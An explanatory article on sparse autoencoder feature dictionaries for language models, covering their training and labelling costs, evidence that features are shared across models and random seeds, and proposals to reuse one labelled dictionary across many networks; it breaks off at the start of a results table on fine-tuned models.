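# Reusing one labelled sparse autoencoder dictionary across many neural networks

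## What is a labelled feature dictionary, and what does it cost to make one for every model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal values of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those values into parts that a person can describe. Each part, called a latent, activates on some kind of input, such as legal vocabulary or the digit 5. An SAE's latents together form its dictionary, and the dictionary is labelled when every latent has a short description. A researcher with a labelled dictionary can list the descriptions of the latents that are active while a model processes a sentence, and can strengthen or suppress a latent to change the model's output.

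Researchers usually build a separate dictionary for each layer of each model. Several research groups now propose building one labelled dictionary and reusing it across many networks. Whether this saves any work depends on what making a dictionary involves.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. Residual stream activations have 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and 5,120 in Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba.

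Most entries do not stand for one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem as polysemanticity, where a single neuron fires in several unrelated contexts, so no short description fits it. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect features to line up with individual entries.

One proposed cause is superposition, a hypothesis that Nelson Elhage and colleagues put forward in 2022. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly, as long as only a few are active at once. If many were active, the overlaps would add up and the features would interfere. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, and the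 task is to find that set. Statisticians and neuroscientists had worked on the same problem since the 1990s under the name sparse dictionary learning.

### How an SAE takes an activation apart

The SAE looks for those directions by trying to rebuild each activation from very few pieces. The version most relevant to dictionary reuse is the TopK SAE, which Leo Gao and colleagues introduced in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, use it as the building block of a dictionary for several models. In two steps it reads:

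$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\mathrm{lat}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. Each row of the encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction one latent detects, and each column of the decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction the same latent adds to the reconstruction. The vector $b$ is an offset common to all activations, and $b_{\mathrm{lat}}$ sets how easily each latent fires. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. TopK then keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, so $z$ is a long list with at most $k$ non-zero entries.

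As a toy example, suppose activations have three entries and the SAE has five latents with $k = 2$. The offset $b$ is zero, each latent writes the same direction it detects, and the activation is (3.1, 3.9, 2.0).

| Latent | Direction | Match with activation | Latent bias | After ReLU | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.10 | −3 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 3.90 | −3 | 0.90 | 0 |
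| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.98 | 0 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The match is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, so latent 4 gets 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98. The reconstruction is 4.98 times direction 4 plus 2.00 times direction 3, or (2.99, 3.98, 2.00), which is close to the original but not equal to it.

Five directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions, and here latents 1 and 2 overlap with latent 4. Without its bias, latent 2 would have ranked second with 3.90 and displaced latent 3. The reconstruction would then have been (2.99, 7.88, 0), which counts one direction twice and misses another. Training has to find directions and biases that avoid this kind of double counting.

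Labels let a reader interpret an SAE's output. Cunningham and colleagues obtained the labels "legal terms and court case references" and words beginning with "w" for two real latents. If we give the first label to latent 4 and the second to latent 3, a reader can tell that the token is a legal term beginning with "w", perhaps "warrant". Without labels, the reader would have only three meaningless numbers.

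Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases to make the reconstruction error small over many activations. Ognev and colleagues minimise the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation, which in the toy case is 0.0196 / 28.82, or about 0.0007. They add a small extra term to revive latents that never fire, called dead latents. Other SAEs enforce sparsity differently. Early ones penalised the total size of the latent values. Google's two large suites use a JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and the number of active latents varies from token to token.

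### Measuring what the reconstruction keeps

Two measures recur in the literature on reuse. The first is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Ognev and colleagues compute it over a large set of tokens $i$ that the SAE did not see in training:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 0. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus FVE.

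FVE treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not the model relies on the part that went missing. The second measure, loss recovered, deals with this by putting the reconstruction back into the model. The experimenter replaces the real activation with the SAE's version, lets the model carry on, and records its loss, which is its error at predicting the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{mean}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_{\mathrm{mean}} - L_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

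$L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, and $L_{\mathrm{mean}}$ is the loss when the mean activation replaces them. A value of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as without it, and 0 means the reconstruction does no better than the mean.

This second number can make an SAE look better than it is. For example, if the loss were 2.5 for the clean model, 2.9 with the SAE and 10.5 with the mean, loss recovered would be 7.6 / 8.0 = 0.95, even though the SAE had raised the loss by 16 per cent. The effect is strongest in the residual stream, because everything later in the network depends on it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gemma Scope* that replacing the residual stream with its mean does far more damage than replacing a single component of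 a layer, and they report the plain increase in loss instead.

Ognev and colleagues trained a dedicated SAE, meaning one made for a single model, on each of four language models with one to two billion parameters. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, of which 128 could fire at once. FVE ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, and loss recovered from 0.94 to 0.97. Even a dedicated SAE therefore leaves out 13% to 19% of the variation, so reused dictionaries have to be judged against that normal range rather than against 1. Neither score measures whether the latents make sense to a person. Lieberum and colleagues write that the field has no agreed metric for the quality of an SAE, and the same team repeated this when it released its second suite a year later.

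### Collecting activations and training

The first step is to run the model over a large amount of text and save its activations. For Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues used text of the same kind as the training data of Gemma 1, the previous generation. They dropped the markers for the start and end of a document and shuffled the rest. Storage is a constraint at this stage, because the 9-billion-parameter model's activations at one place in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, or about 14 kilobytes per token. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes.

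The team wanted to train many SAEs, with different sizes and degrees of sparsity, on the same activations. It found that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Reusing stored activations is already a modest form of amortisation, the spreading of a one-time cost over many uses. But it only works within one model, because the next model produces different activations, which also have to be generated and stored.

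The next step is training the SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 latents, on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, the 8 billion tokens they used for an SAE of this width take about 24 hours. The total compute is much larger because they trained many SAEs. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. The team trained SAEs on the output of both parts and on the residual stream, which makes three per layer. With 26 layers in the smaller model, 42 in the larger and two dictionary widths for each, that makes 408 SAEs. Counting the versions with different sparsity, the release has more than 2,000.

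The total was over 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, by the paper's estimate. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) also put the total at about 15 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding one part of that model's training. The second figure is perhaps the better evidence that interpretability can add substantially to the compute a model requires.

Researchers have since repeated this work in two more suites. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, covered five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and also trained several SAE variants that follow computations across layers. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times the earlier figure, and over a trillion trained parameters in total. In May 2026, the Qwen Team at Alibaba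 released *Qwen-Scope*, which has a separate SAE for every layer of seven models.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Qwen-Scope (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B in full, 27B at three layers | Gemma 3 at five sizes, base and chat versions | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
| SAEs | Over 400, or over 2,000 with sparsity variants | Three sites in every layer, several widths | 544 (own count, with sparsity variants) |
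| Latents per SAE | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Latents in total | Over 30 million (without sparsity variants) | – | About 37 million (own count, with sparsity variants) |
| Training tokens per SAE | 4 to 16 billion | – | – |
| Stored data | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes | – |

The missing figures, shown as dashes, make it harder to estimate the resources a new suite would need. The training section of *Qwen-Scope* contains no token count or compute figure, and the published totals for Gemma Scope 2 cover storage and parameters but not tokens. Gemma Scope remains the best-documented case, although it is more than two years old. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* reports a very large SAE, with 16 million latents, trained on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 40 billion tokens.

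Dedicated SAEs can also take much less computation than any of this. Ognev and colleagues trained theirs on 3.9 million token positions at a single layer of each model, with up to 64 passes over the same data. All their experiments, including every baseline and abandoned run, took roughly 260 hours on a single graphics processor. Training on 8 billion tokens uses about 2,000 times as much text, though the repeated passes narrow the gap in computation. The computation a new SAE needs therefore depends heavily on which SAE it is. Google needed a data centre to train SAEs of several widths on every layer of several models, while a researcher who wants one layer of a small model needs an afternoon.

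### Writing the labels

A trained SAE is a list of numbered directions without names. Traditionally, a person names each latent by reading the snippets of text on which it fires most strongly and writing down what they have in common. This is slow, and people have done it only on samples. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared labelling by hand with labelling by language models on an SAE for GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. Of the SAE's roughly 132,000 latents, one researcher labelled 35 and language models labelled 350.

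The automated method follows the same steps with a language model as the reader. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built the pipeline that much later work uses in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model being studied and its SAE over 10 million tokens and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they selected 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked where it fired and how strongly, and asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for a short description of the pattern.

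If the labelling model is given only the snippets that activate a feature most strongly, it writes specific labels that don't fit weaker activations. Snippets from the whole range of activation strengths can lead to labels so broad that they exclude almost nothing, but Paulo and colleagues found that these labels performed better overall.

Some latents fire too rarely to be labelled reliably. In one Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,000 latents, an average of 15 per cent per layer never fired in the 10 million tokens, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. Fewer latents were this inactive when the text was closer to the SAE's training data. Still, a large dictionary described as "fully labelled" usually lacks labels for some rare features, which may well be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

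### Checking the labels

A label is a guess until somebody tests it on new text. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a classifier and test whether a second language model, given only the label, can predict where the latent is active. In detection scoring, the second model is given a mixture of snippets and picks out those on which the latent should be active. In fuzzing, it is given snippets with certain tokens marked, some of them wrongly, and identifies which markings are right. In simulation, the older method, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token, and those predictions are correlated with the actual activations. This takes far more computation than detection or fuzzing.

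To check whether these scores agree with human judgement, the team had people rate 81 labels against 700 snippets on a four-point scale, from unrelated to a full description. Fuzzing agreed best with the raters, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. A cheaper test based on text similarity reached only 0.32. The affordable scores therefore approximate human judgement fairly well, at least on this sample of 81 labels.

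Paulo and colleagues found that labels written by Llama 3.1 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were similar in quality to a person's. EleutherAI had already reached the same view, but cautioned that people do not write labels to score well on fuzzing and detection, and that labels people find helpful may need a different test. The comparison included only 35 human labels, so it could easily have missed a moderate human advantage. Google's interpretability team included human ratings in its report on the first Gemma Scope, while McDougall and colleagues used only automated scoring for the second.

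Matching a person's label is also a modest standard. Cunningham and colleagues print the first five labels from one of their dictionaries, without selection. Their simulation scores, where 1 is perfect, range from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57. Ognev and colleagues applied a strict threshold for clarity, roughly whether the description picks out its latent, and only 4 to 10 per cent of the labels on their dedicated SAEs passed. That share depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Still, the prices that follow are for labelling every latent, and not all of those labels will be good.

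### What one labelled dictionary costs

Take a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the size in the SharedSAE experiments and the smallest in Qwen-Scope.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that automated labelling costs 200 dollars per million labels, or 6.55 dollars for the whole dictionary. Checking the labels costs much more than writing them, because each label is tested against a hundred snippets. With Llama 70B as the judge, they estimate 676 dollars per 100,000 latents for fuzzing and 588 for detection, or 414 dollars for both tests on this dictionary. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the same two tests would cost about 3,800 dollars. The most expensive form of simulation with Claude would cost some 72,000 dollars, which helps explain why researchers wanted an alternative.

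*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports paying about 50 dollars to run the same pipeline on 540 latents from a small Llama model, with 5 dollars going to the labels and 45 to the scores. At that rate, 32,768 latents would cost about 3,000 dollars. Writing each label cost about 46 times as much as the estimate of 200 dollars per million labels implies. The choice of model could explain much of the difference, since EleutherAI priced a million labels at 160 dollars with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 3,400 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

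Manual labelling has no comparable price, because the studies above report how many latents or labels people handled but not how many minutes each latent took. The human rows in the table below therefore rest on assumptions: five minutes to read the examples and write a label, a second person who rates it on nine snippets at 20 seconds each, and a wage of 30 dollars an hour. The times and the wage are guesses, but nine snippets per label is about what Paulo and colleagues' raters did.

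| Route | Dollars per latent | Dollars for 32,768 latents |
|---|---|---|
| People write labels (assumed time and wage) | 2.50 | 81,900 |
| People rate labels (assumed time and wage) | 1.50 | 49,200 |
| Llama 3.1 70B writes labels | 0.0002 | 7 |
| Llama 70B scores by fuzzing and detection | 0.013 | 414 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores by fuzzing and detection | 0.117 | 3,800 |
| Writing and scoring at the rate of the 540-latent bill | 0.093 | 3,000 |

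Human labelling takes about 4,400 hours, or more than two working years, and costs around $131,000. Automated labelling costs roughly $400 to $4,000. Human labelling would still cost far more if the assumed minutes were halved or doubled. The automated prices date from 2024 and 2025 and are based on models that are now old, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Writing labels for all 30 million latents in the Gemma Scope suite would cost about $6,000 at $200 per million, and scoring them with Llama 70B would cost about $380,000. Writing the labels by hand would take 2.5 million hours at five minutes each. In practice, teams label and score selected SAEs. Paulo and colleagues, for example, released labels for some Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries.

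### The case for paying once

All of this work produces a description of only one model. The Qwen Team writes in *Qwen-Scope* that each SAE belongs to a specific layer of a specific model. Latent 512 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 512 in another, and two SAEs can differ in many of their latents even when they learn from the same data. So nobody can simply copy the labels to a new model, which needs its own activations, SAE, labels and tests.

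Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, call this recurring work a "transparency tax". It consists of training components such as SAEs for each new model, labelling them manually or semi-automatically, and validating the result. They argue that this work cannot keep pace with new model releases. If every release, including each variant of an existing model, needs its own round of work, most models will not get a labelled dictionary.

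They propose spreading the cost across models by making one high-quality labelled dictionary, which they call a Concept Atlas, and connecting each new model to it with a linear map. The map is fitted on text that both the new model and the dictionary's original model process. The new model then inherits the labels at what they call "minimal marginal cost". They estimate a saving of one to two orders of magnitude per model. This works only if different models represent similar concepts in similar ways, which they expect because of two hypotheses about neural networks.

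Ognev and colleagues make the same argument and add that a new model needs not only another SAE and another set of descriptions, but also new versions of any analyses people had built on the old latents. Somebody who has spent months finding out which latents signal a certain behaviour loses that work when the numbering changes. This may be the most persuasive part of the argument, but nobody has published an estimate of how much work redoing the analyses would take.

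Labelling by hand is expensive enough to justify considerable effort to avoid repeating it. Automated labelling of one dictionary, however, costs less than many research groups spend on a single workstation, so skipping that step for a new model saves little unless the labels need heavy validation or the dictionary covers many layers. The larger saving has to come from activations and training, and its size depends on which dedicated SAE is used for comparison. Puri and colleagues fit their maps on half a million short passages, or some 15 million tokens. That is several hundred times less text than is used to train a Gemma Scope SAE, but about four times more than was used for the dedicated SAEs in the SharedSAE experiments.

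## Why expect different models to share features at all?

The linear map that Puri and colleagues propose can only work if each model represents concepts as directions, because directions are all that an SAE can store. Different models must also arrange those directions similarly enough for a simple map to connect them. Each requirement corresponds to a hypothesis that researchers dispute.

### Concepts as directions

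The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activation space. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch formalized it in 2024. They defined a concept by counterfactual pairs, outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies three senses of the hypothesis in their work: the differences within all pairs lie in one subspace; a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can measure the concept; and adding a direction to the activation changes the concept in the output. An SAE relies on the last two, since its encoder measures along directions and its decoder adds them back.

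Park and colleagues showed that the three senses coincide if one measures angles between directions in a suitable way. There is room to choose because a model's predictions do not fix the angles. A language model scores each candidate token $y$ by multiplying its last activation $\lambda(x)$ with a vector $\gamma(y)$ that belongs to the token. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, we can replace the two vectors with

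$$\ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x), \qquad g(y) = A\,\big(\gamma(y)-\bar\gamma_0\big)$$

for any invertible matrix $A$ and any constant vector $\bar\gamma_0$, and the predictions stay the same. In the product, $A$ cancels against its inverse. The constant shifts every token's score by the same amount, which makes no difference to the probabilities. Two models could therefore make identical predictions while their coordinates differ by an arbitrary invertible linear map, so the most anyone can expect is agreement up to such a map. This derivation covers only the last layer, and SAEs usually sit further down. But the question of what counts as "the same" is general. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as equivalent.

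The formal version also covers less than an SAE user needs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that no specific pair of tokens defines truthfulness. The survey makes the same point about the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic's researchers found with an SAE, and SAEs produce many latents of that kind. Some concepts may not be single directions. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which latents for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The recurring circle is encouraging for reuse, but an SAE has to split it into separate directions and could do so in many places.

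### Do models converge?

The linear representation hypothesis concerns one model at a time. For similarity between models, researchers usually cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, converge on a shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances. The paper suggests three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks are biased towards simple solutions.

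They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world of discrete events, which images and text both record without loss. Suppose a model learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. At the optimum, its vectors for observations $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together and $c$ is a constant. The fraction depends only on the events, so an image model and a text model end up with the same table of products, apart from the constant. A table of products does not determine the vectors, however, because rotating all of them together leaves every product unchanged. Even perfect convergence would fix how inputs relate to one another without fixing which directions belong in a dictionary.

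Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image and caption pair, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten on average. The team left open whether this was strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

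Two papers from 2026 argue that the evidence is weaker than it looked. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that several common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider models get higher scores by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They repeatedly shuffled the pairing of inputs to estimate the scores expected by chance, then recalibrated the original scores. After this correction, convergence in the overall shape of the representation spaces largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained.

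*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the surviving agreement is coarse. In a small collection, two models can give an item the same nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also tested 55 language models and found that on reasoning benchmarks the strongest recent ones no longer follow the upward trend.

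Shared architecture may also account for some of the measured similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a higher similarity score between language models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is no consensus on what the models are supposed to converge to.

Most of this dispute is about comparing images with text, but most proposals for reuse connect one language model to another, where the evidence is much better. In the same enlarged collections, pairs of models that process the same kind of input kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also compared how six language models from different families rank the similarities among captions for one category of object, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This supports a map between language models, although the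 comparison used whole captions and an SAE works on single tokens.

### Matching dictionaries after training

A more direct test is to train separate SAEs on two models and look for latents that do the same job. Their directions are in different spaces, so researchers compare when the latents fire. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did this for Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and a Mamba model of similar size, which has no attention and carries information forward in a running state. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through each. For every Pythia latent, they then took the highest correlation with any Mamba latent:

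$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

where $v$ lists a latent's values over all the tokens. The average was 0.74, and more than 30 per cent of Pythia latents had a partner above 0.95. Matches also tended to appear at corresponding depths, so a latent in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its partner around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. Individual neurons showed almost no such correspondence.

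This measure is generous because it takes each latent's best match from about 590,000 candidates and allows several latents to share the same match. The best matches were also the least interesting, mostly latents that fire on a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Latents for more complex patterns typically reached correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but with different strengths on each example. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

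Lan and colleagues were stricter about what counts as a pair. They began with the same kind of correlation, which requires both models to use the same tokenizer. They then discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs that shared no keyword among their five strongest tokens. Finally, they removed cases where several latents had the same partner. This left between 10 and 30 per cent of the pairs, typically about 20, but only 7 per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B.

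The team then used two measures to check whether the remaining latents were arranged alike in the two models. SVCCA finds linear combinations of the two sets of decoder directions that correlate as strongly as possible, while RSA compares the distances between latents. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, against 0.0004. The gap between the SVCCA and RSA scores suggests that the two arrangements line up fairly well after stretching and rotating, but that the distances differ. A general linear map is therefore more likely to work than a pure rotation.

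The score of 0.70 covers only latents that had already passed several tests of agreement, so it does not describe the whole dictionary. The share that passes depends on the SAEs as well as on the models. When Lan and colleagues used their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs remained. With public SAEs, some trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20 to 30 per cent remained. A low share can therefore mean that the models differ or that the SAEs are poor.

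### Different seeds, different latents

The same problem appears even when the model does not change. An SAE starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

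By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents, and two with 131,000 on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the share of latents with a counterpart. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with 86.5 per cent accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside words. Unmatched latents had lower label scores on average, but a sizeable fraction scored well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space, but that researchers should not treat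 it as a complete list of the features a model uses.

Wang and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.81 between two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same Pythia model. The correlation was 0.76 for two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba. Most of the Mamba comparison's shortfall from a perfect score therefore appears even when the language model stays the same. Their SAEs used an older design that penalises the total size of the latent values, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more consistent across seeds than TopK. The SharedSAE experiments use TopK, so seed dependence is a larger concern there.

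### Stable latents and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) replied in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that change with the seed matter less than one would expect from how many there are. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could fire at once. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to that latent's was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it had one in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable. The paper also gives a second count for the same layer and dictionary size, with 45 per cent stable and 8 per cent unstable.

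The team tested which latents matter by deleting some from the SAE and measuring how much the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions got worse. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for stable latents firing more often (on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 per cent for unstable ones). Removing the unstable latents still had little effect, while removing far fewer stable latents made both much worse.

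The labels of stable and unstable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on expressions of purpose such as "so as to". OpenAI's GPT-5 distinguished the two groups from the labels alone with 88 per cent accuracy.

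Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest that some latents fail to reappear because two dictionaries can describe the same space with different axes. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both rebuild the activation (2, 1, 3) exactly, the first with the values 2, 1 and 3 and the second with 1, 2 and 3. Yet no direction in one dictionary has a similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so no pair would match at a threshold of 0.7.

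Sparsity normally determines which axes an SAE uses. The first dictionary can rebuild (3, 0, 0) with one latent and the second cannot, so sparsity would favour the first for activations like that. The choice becomes ambiguous when many features share few dimensions. The team showed this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from any seed. They also recovered the plane, but an individual latent in it reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time.

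In GPT-2, the decoder directions of unstable latents also occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the subspace from one seed fitted the unstable latents from another seed well. The effect was weaker than in the artificial case. By the team's measure, unstable latents still spread over 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. The team says it has not shown that this causes every unstable latent.

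How much instability there is depends on the type of SAE. These are the results for the same layer of GPT-2 at similar levels of sparsity:

| SAE type | Latents active per token | FVE | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a size penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one SAE trained for several values of $k$) | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
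| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The types of sparse autoencoder that reconstruct best are the least stable. Longer training improves stability up to a point, but with TopK about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The reply only partly answers the objection. On average, a latent in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, far more than the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia. But Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, used a smaller dictionary and worked on the residual stream rather than the output of an MLP. At most 4 per cent of latents were unstable in their largest model, Gemma 2 2B, compared with 47 per cent for one layer of Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 65,536 latents. Nobody has repeated the test on a model and dictionary as large as those that produced the 30 per cent figure.

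### A shared dictionary is partly a convention

Even if two models have very similar activation spaces, more than one dictionary can describe them. When a feature has its own direction, independent SAEs tend to find it, and a shared dictionary will probably include it. Otherwise, several sets of latents fit about equally well, and the random seed determines which one an SAE learns. A shared dictionary uses the same set for every model, which makes the models easier to compare, even though another set would have worked about as well.

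Some dictionaries make better conventions than others. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Its average label score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but its scores on two tests of how well its latents isolate a concept fell slightly. Training several SAEs to make one dictionary is wasteful for a single model, but could be worthwhile if many models will use it.

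Ognev and colleagues therefore treat both hypotheses as background and claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. They train it on several models at once, which forces the models to share latents from the start, instead of searching for matches afterwards. Neither hypothesis is enough to determine whether a label remains accurate when it is applied to another model.

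## Does an SAE still work after its model is fine-tuned or compressed?

Many models are altered copies of older ones. A developer might fine-tune a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model that follows instructions, or compress a model to run on cheaper hardware. The copy starts from the original's weights, so its activations use largely the same coordinates and nobody has to fit a map between the two models. The easiest way to reuse the original's SAE is therefore to apply it and its labels to the copy unchanged.

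### Swapping in the base model's SAE

Researchers usually test an old SAE on the fine-tuned or compressed model by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, then measuring loss and fraction of variance explained (FVE). They compare the results with those of an SAE trained on the new model.

Researchers first ran this test in 2024 on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. For Mistral, they trained one SAE with about 131,000 latents on the middle layer of each version. Both SAEs learned from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. These are the results when both run inside the chat version:

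| Test text | SAE trained on | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
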